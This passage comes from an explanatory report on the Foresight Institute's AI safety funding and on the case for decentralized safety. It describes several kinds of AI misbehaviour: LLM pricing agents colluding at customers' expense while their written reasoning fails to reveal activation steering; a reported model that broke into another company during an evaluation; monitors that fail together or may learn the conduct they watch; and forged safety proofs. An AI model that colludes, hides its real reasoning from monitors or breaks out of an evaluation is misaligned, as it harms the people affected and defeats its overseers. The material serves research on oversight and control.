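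| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximize profit, with internal steering toward competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |

Telling the agents not to collude raised prices and lowered profits. Riemer and colleagues count this as evidence that collusion survives explicit instructions. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the uncertainty range around the 0.19 includes zero. The small model may just have become confused. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, a more capable model.

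In the steering experiment, the researchers found the moments that had most increased or reduced later collusion and compared the model's internal activity in the two groups. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it reasoned could push prices almost to the competitive level or raise the profit gain to 0.78. But the written reasoning showed no sign of the change. When the model judged this reasoning, its estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32 and 34 percent regardless of the steering. None of the seven AI judges tested could track the shift in behavior.

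They conclude that regulators should test how pricing agents behave before companies use them, since reading the agents' reasoning is not enough. The experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can fail to match its behavior when somebody alters its internals. It is weaker evidence about unaltered models, whose reasoning looked different when the prompt openly told them to collude.

The market is a harder case for Foresight than the assistants that flooded the doctor's website. The assistants' owners lost by failing to cooperate, but in the market the owners gain by cooperating, at their customers' expense. Both sellers are independent and neither is in control, so dividing power between them doesn't protect anyone else.

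### Agents that read each other's code

Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation partly funded *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which is about games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Being able to read the other's code can make cooperation safer. In the website example, both assistants flooded the site and each owner got a payoff of 1, but each would have got 3 if both assistants had waited.

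Suppose each owner submits a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and floods otherwise. Two such programs both wait, so each owner gets 3. If one owner switches to a different program, the other owner's program floods, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even without a central authority to enforce it.

The rule is fragile because even a harmless difference in the code would set off the flooding. A language model might do better by working out what the other program does, though a player could deliberately make its code hard to understand. Two programs that always flood are still an equilibrium, so the owners might end up with those instead.

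Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, another grantee, published a review of the open security problems in systems of many interacting agents, including a classification of the threats.

### The AI Nodes

In November 2025 Foresight announced AI Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin, hubs that offer office space, events and locally owned computing power. It was concerned that computing power, talent and decision-making were becoming concentrated in a few companies. People without a grant could apply for free office space or computing time, but Foresight funded people who did not take part in a Node only in exceptional cases.

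Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists a budget of about $3 million a year. This appears to be roughly 40 percent less than in 2025, and AI safety funding probably fell by more, because the $3 million also had to cover longevity and nanotechnology. Foresight had previously funded those two areas through separate small grants, and it exempted them from the AI safety criteria. The other five areas were security, private AI, cooperative AI, AI for science and forecasting, and neurotechnology.

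Foresight also began to favor "AI-first" projects, which use AI to do work that would otherwise be too slow or expensive. It wanted applicants to spend money on computing and automation instead of large teams.

### The call that closed in October 2026

Foresight's latest call, also titled *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on October 31, 2026. Reviews take about three months, so decisions should come in early 2027. Applicants could let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which might offer more funding. By the time the call closed, Foresight had added a Node in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI and was inviting other groups to start their own.

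The call also requires grantees to release their code, data and outputs, whereas Foresight had previously only preferred open-source projects. Open release lets others check and reuse the work, but the requirement is a poor fit for some of the projects Foresight wants to fund. For example, the call covers ways to let outsiders assess an AI laboratory without leaking its secrets, and an assessor could hardly publish the laboratory's confidential data.

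*I. Local Compute*, the first part of the Foresight Institute's call, says that five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Researchers who rent from such companies may expose private data, face rising prices or lose access. Foresight therefore wants computer clusters that an ordinary person could set up at home and that might pay for themselves by selling spare capacity. It supports the case for openness by noting that Peterson coined the term "open source software" in 1998.

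Owning the hardware would give people more privacy and a more dependable supply, but not much influence over the most powerful models, which take far more computing power to train than a home cluster could provide. The clusters would also depend on companies continuing to release models that anyone can download.

### Decentralized alignment and human control

The second part, *II. Coordination and accountability*, returns to how multiple AI systems can keep one another in check. In it, the Foresight Institute asks for agents that monitor each other, methods of verifying their work, and safeguards that no single party controls. Foresight acknowledges that tools for cooperation also make collusion easier, and wants projects to address both together.

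One approach it favors comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Combining everyone's preferences into a single goal is difficult, so agents would instead agree on boundaries that each will respect, such as control over a person's body or a company's private data. Boundaries could act as Schelling points, choices that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to do the same. If cooperation failed, everyone would still have something secure to fall back on. The agents would still have to agree on where the boundaries lie, and some harms may not cross any boundary, such as overcharging customers through silent collusion between two sellers.

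Foresight also asks when people should keep control of a decision. It suggests that control is worth keeping if it improves the result, if people have a right to it even when keeping it has drawbacks, or if they could never get it back. In other cases, insisting on control may waste the benefits of AI. It may also create "oversight theatre", as when an official approves every recommendation a machine makes without having time to check any. Foresight would fund evidence and practical tools for telling these cases apart. Whether people could regain control is likely to be the hardest test to apply, because a series of small, reversible decisions to delegate may add up to something irreversible.

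### AI insurance

The call's most novel subject is insurance. Foresight wrote that events in the summer of 2026 had exposed gaps in oversight. An unreleased model had broken into another company during an evaluation, and nobody had been required to file an incident report. The US Department of Commerce had restricted exports of two models with little notice, cutting off researchers' access overnight. Insurers could judge risk independently of both the laboratories and the government.

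If a laboratory has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident costing $500 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year. If better security halved the risk, the premium could fall by $5 million, so the laboratory would save money if that security cost less than $5 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the laboratory carefully, since it would lose money by underestimating the danger.

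The incentive disappears for the worst disasters. A laboratory worth $20 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so its owners would bear at most 2 percent of the loss, and no insurer could cover the rest. Foresight recognizes this problem and suggests studying several remedies. AI developers could insure one another, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Courts could also hold laboratories liable for near misses, while they still had the money to pay, but someone would have to estimate how much damage each near miss could have caused.

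The final part of the call covers brain emulation, nanotechnology and longevity. In *III. AI-first science*, Foresight still presents emulation as a possible alternative to misaligned AI, but it funds longevity to help people alive today survive until advanced AI can do much more for their health.

### The fellowship

In 2017, Duettmann started Foresight's fellowship, a one-year program for early-career scientists, engineers and innovators. Fellows get access to Foresight's network and opportunities to present their work. Foresight's descriptions do not mention a salary or stipend. The program covers all of Foresight's subjects and had 43 fellows in 2024. According to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology*, seven places a year go to neurotechnology.

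Jasper Götting, a fellow in 2025, works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released a test of how well AI models can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, some involving images. The leading models did better than expert virologists. AI help with these problems could also be useful to someone making a biological weapon, and the test makes that danger easier to measure.

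Dean Thomas, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, is a fellow and a grantee. He wants automated laboratories to run experiments from digital designs, so that chemists anywhere could order an experiment and get standardized results. Those results would go into an international library for training AI.

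## How outsiders have judged Foresight's approach

Very few outsiders have published opinions of Foresight's AI work, and most of those who have were deciding where to give money. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of what the grants achieved. Foresight said in its Manifund appeal that it planned to evaluate the program and individual grants, but it doesn't seem to have released any results. The general idea of decentralized safety has received more scrutiny, mostly from people who were not writing about Foresight.

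### Funders and reviewers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the most useful opinion, though it is only a few sentences long. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he recommended Foresight's AI grants with "low confidence", but he meant even this as high praise because most organizations would not make his list. He thought the grants could reach people outside the usual AI safety circles. Foresight's other activities seemed good to him, but he had not investigated them. He disclosed that he had advised Foresight on a small number of potential grants.

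Mowshowitz was more doubtful about whole brain emulation, one of the subjects Foresight funds. In his entry on Carbon Copies, another nonprofit, he wrote that he would gamble on the technology if it could arrive in time to matter. He had little confidence that it would work, but he hadn't studied the science in detail.

He was also an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on his donations. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $175,000 for Foresight, about half a percent of the round's $34.33 million total. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator, and software combines these judgments. The fund published the amounts without the evaluators' reasons.

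Of the $175,000, $142,000 came from the three evaluators on the fund's "Freedom Track" and $33,000 from the six on its main track. Mowshowitz was one of the three, but he had decided not to support organizations that pass money on to others, since he could fund good projects directly. Most of the $142,000 therefore probably reflects the views of the other two, Nell Watson and an anonymous evaluator. The fund also simulated an evaluator with the group's average opinion, and this simulation allocated nothing to Foresight. This is weak evidence against Foresight, because the simulation also allocated nothing to MIRI, which received a recommendation of $1.6 million.

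Foresight used Andrew Critch's work on boundaries in its 2026 grant call, and Critch leads the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn. The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, so the 2025 figure may no longer be the latest.

The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a larger award for different work, a recommended $485,000 to expand Existential Hope, a Foresight program that develops hopeful visions of the future to guide technology. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, also of the institute, had spoken at Foresight's meetings, so the two awards come from overlapping groups of people. Neither award is evidence of whether the AI safety grants worked.

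When the Foresight Institute announced the grants on LessWrong, a forum where people often argue about AI risk, one reader thanked the institute and another was excited to apply. Neither discussed whether Foresight had chosen the right subjects.

### The nanotechnology critics

Foresight's earlier critics did more damage. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* that the molecular assemblers Drexler had proposed were impossible. Neighboring atoms affect every atom in a chemical reaction, so Smalley thought an assembler would need many tiny arms to control them all. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they carried.

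Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions need only one moving part, because a surface can hold the other reactant still. They added that the ribosome builds proteins in living cells without running into the "fat fingers" or "sticky fingers" problem. Smalley accepted in 2003 that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that it needs water and cannot make steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would hold molecules in position mechanically and would not need water. The argument ended with each man accusing the other of misunderstanding the subject.

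Ed Regis wrote in *Wired* in 2004 that Drexler had ended up on the margins of a field he helped create. By then the US government was putting most of its nanotechnology money into materials science and very small devices, and little into the machines Foresight had been founded to promote. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block criticized Drexler and the futurists around the institute more directly. He thought they owed too much to science fiction, and that researchers should keep their distance to avoid what he called the "giggle factor".

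These attacks hurt Foresight's standing among scientists, but they have little bearing on its AI program. Smalley's objection was about chemistry, and Block's was largely about reputation. The idea of mechanical assembly also still has some supporters outside Foresight. Mowshowitz recommended, with medium confidence, the nonprofit Speculative Technologies, whose interests include the kind of nanomachines Drexler described.

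### Spreading power and spreading danger

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against letting many people control dangerous technology, though he was writing about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom argued that if anyone could have made them at home, cities might not have survived, because a few people are always willing to cause mass destruction even if it kills them.

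The arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. If *N* people can make it and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*N*</sup>

If 1,000 people could make the weapon, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1 percent. With a million people, the chance is 63 percent. With a billion, about 1,000 people would use it, and a defense that stopped 99.9 percent of attacks would still let about one through.

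Bostrom concluded that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective policing, stronger global government or both, depending on the danger. He described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and warned that it could make tyranny permanent. He did not claim to know that such a technology is possible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, took the danger seriously but proposed a different remedy. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that favor defense, especially those that work without a central authority. Cleaner indoor air slows an engineered virus and secure software resists attacks, no matter who is responsible. These defenses limit harm without requiring anyone to watch a billion people to find the 1,000 who are dangerous.

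Buterin also gave a reason to be careful with the 2017 paper's example of Switzerland, which it had cited as a success for divided power. He attributed this success partly to clever politics and partly to mountains, which made the country easy to defend. If he is right, divided power may last only where defense is already easier than attack, and it would be a mistake to expect the same result from dividing power over a technology that favors attackers.

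Buterin didn't think defensive technology was a complete answer to superintelligence. He preferred to try legal liability first, but in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permission. The control would be central, but the three bodies would have little discretion, because the same signatures would cover every chip and they could not shut down one country or company while letting its rivals continue.

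In its 2026 call on local compute, Foresight Institute conceded that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways" and replied that centralization has risks too. That is true, but it doesn't settle which capabilities are too dangerous to spread. The answer probably varies by subject. A software patch can reach millions of computers in a day, while a virus can keep spreading during the months it takes to make and distribute a vaccine.

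Foresight's funding follows this distinction only partly. It supports defensive work such as finding and fixing security flaws, which Buterin's argument favors. But in 2025 it also asked for open-source research agents that users could adapt to different fields, and attack may be easier than defense in some of those fields. The 2026 call requires grantees to publish their code, and nobody can recall code once others have copied it, so Foresight would have to judge whether a project's field favors attack before it awards a grant.

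### AI agents as one another's police

The decentralized approach needs the many parties that hold power to restrain one another. Mowshowitz doubted that very capable AI systems would stay separate enough to do this. In an entry on a Carnegie Mellon University group that studies cooperation among AI agents, he wrote that sufficiently capable agents should be able to act as if they were one. They might read each other's code, as the programs in Foresight's open-source games did, or prove that their decisions are linked. He was judging another organization, but if he is right, a world with thousands of advanced AI systems could behave much like a world with one.

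Even agents that stay separate may fail to prevent one another's violations. In a system of mutual monitoring, agents catch one another's violations, which is meant to discourage further ones. But a monitor has to look at bad behavior to detect it, and an AI model might imitate what it sees, so monitoring could spread the behavior it is supposed to stop.

Having many monitors may also make a system seem safer than it is. If five monitors each miss a violation 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5 percent chance that something corrupts all five at once, the system fails at least 5 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more monitors with the same weakness would not help.

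Agents whose only job is to inspect other agents might be more reliable, particularly if they run on different models and nobody rewards them for the results of the agents they watch. Developers could test their independence by exposing them to cheating and checking whether they still report it.

Even an independent monitor can miss a lot. In the pricing experiment that Foresight supported, the AI judges who read the sellers' written reasoning could not tell when steering had made the sellers collude more.

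Foresight anticipated part of the problem in its 2026 call on coordination, where it acknowledged that distributed systems "have their own complex failure modes" but argued that concentrating oversight in one institution or model is also risky. Its interest in verification may lead to a better answer than having agents monitor each other, because an outside check, such as a computer-verified proof that a program works, cannot learn bad behavior from the agents it checks.

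### How much cryptography can guarantee

Verification often depends on cryptography, especially when the parties want to keep their data secret. Foresight's approach relies partly on the hope that mathematically guaranteed security will hold no matter how intelligent attackers become.

Most cryptographic guarantees are conditional. A designer proves that breaking a system would require solving a certain mathematical problem, then assumes nobody can solve it in a reasonable time. A more intelligent attacker could not overturn the proof but might find a way to solve the problem.

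People have broken cryptographic algorithms without advanced AI. In 2022 the researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer. The standards the US government published in 2024 use different mathematics, but their security also depends on certain problems being hard to solve.

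Of the tools Foresight favors, object capabilities inside a single computer are the least exposed, because the operating system enforces them without encryption. Programs that pass references between computers usually need encryption to protect those references.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more vulnerable because several widely used SNARKs rely on hard problems about elliptic curves to stop people from proving false statements. If someone solved those problems, the SNARKs would still hide secret data, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but an AI laboratory could forge a proof that its model had passed a safety test, and its rivals would accept it. Engineers can build other proofs from hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. These proofs are usually longer, but cryptographers expect them to resist quantum computers.

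Some forms of secure multi-party computation don't rely on unproved assumptions. They split each secret into random pieces and give one to each participant. A small group learns nothing from its pieces, but a large enough group can recover the secret by pooling them. A designer who uses this method doesn't have to worry about a mathematical breakthrough, but again has to worry about collusion, which might be among AI agents holding the pieces.

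If an AI system found a way to break widely used cryptography, that would also complicate the dispute over concentrated power. The only company with such a model could warn governments first and keep the method secret while everyone switched to safer algorithms. If the model were running on thousands of home clusters, someone might use the weakness before anyone gave a warning. But secrecy would also mean that a few people knew how to attack systems everyone else depends on, and outsiders could not check how they used that knowledge.

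Foresight has funded work that could help. In 2025 it asked for provably secure systems, scalable cryptography that protects privacy, and AI tools that find flaws and formally verify critical software. Formal verification can show that a program carries out an algorithm correctly, but not that the problem the algorithm relies on is unsolvable in practice. Systems meant to last would therefore also need a way to replace a broken algorithm quickly. A company can set a date for its own switch, but a network with nobody in charge has to persuade its members, and any member that delays may leave the others vulnerable.
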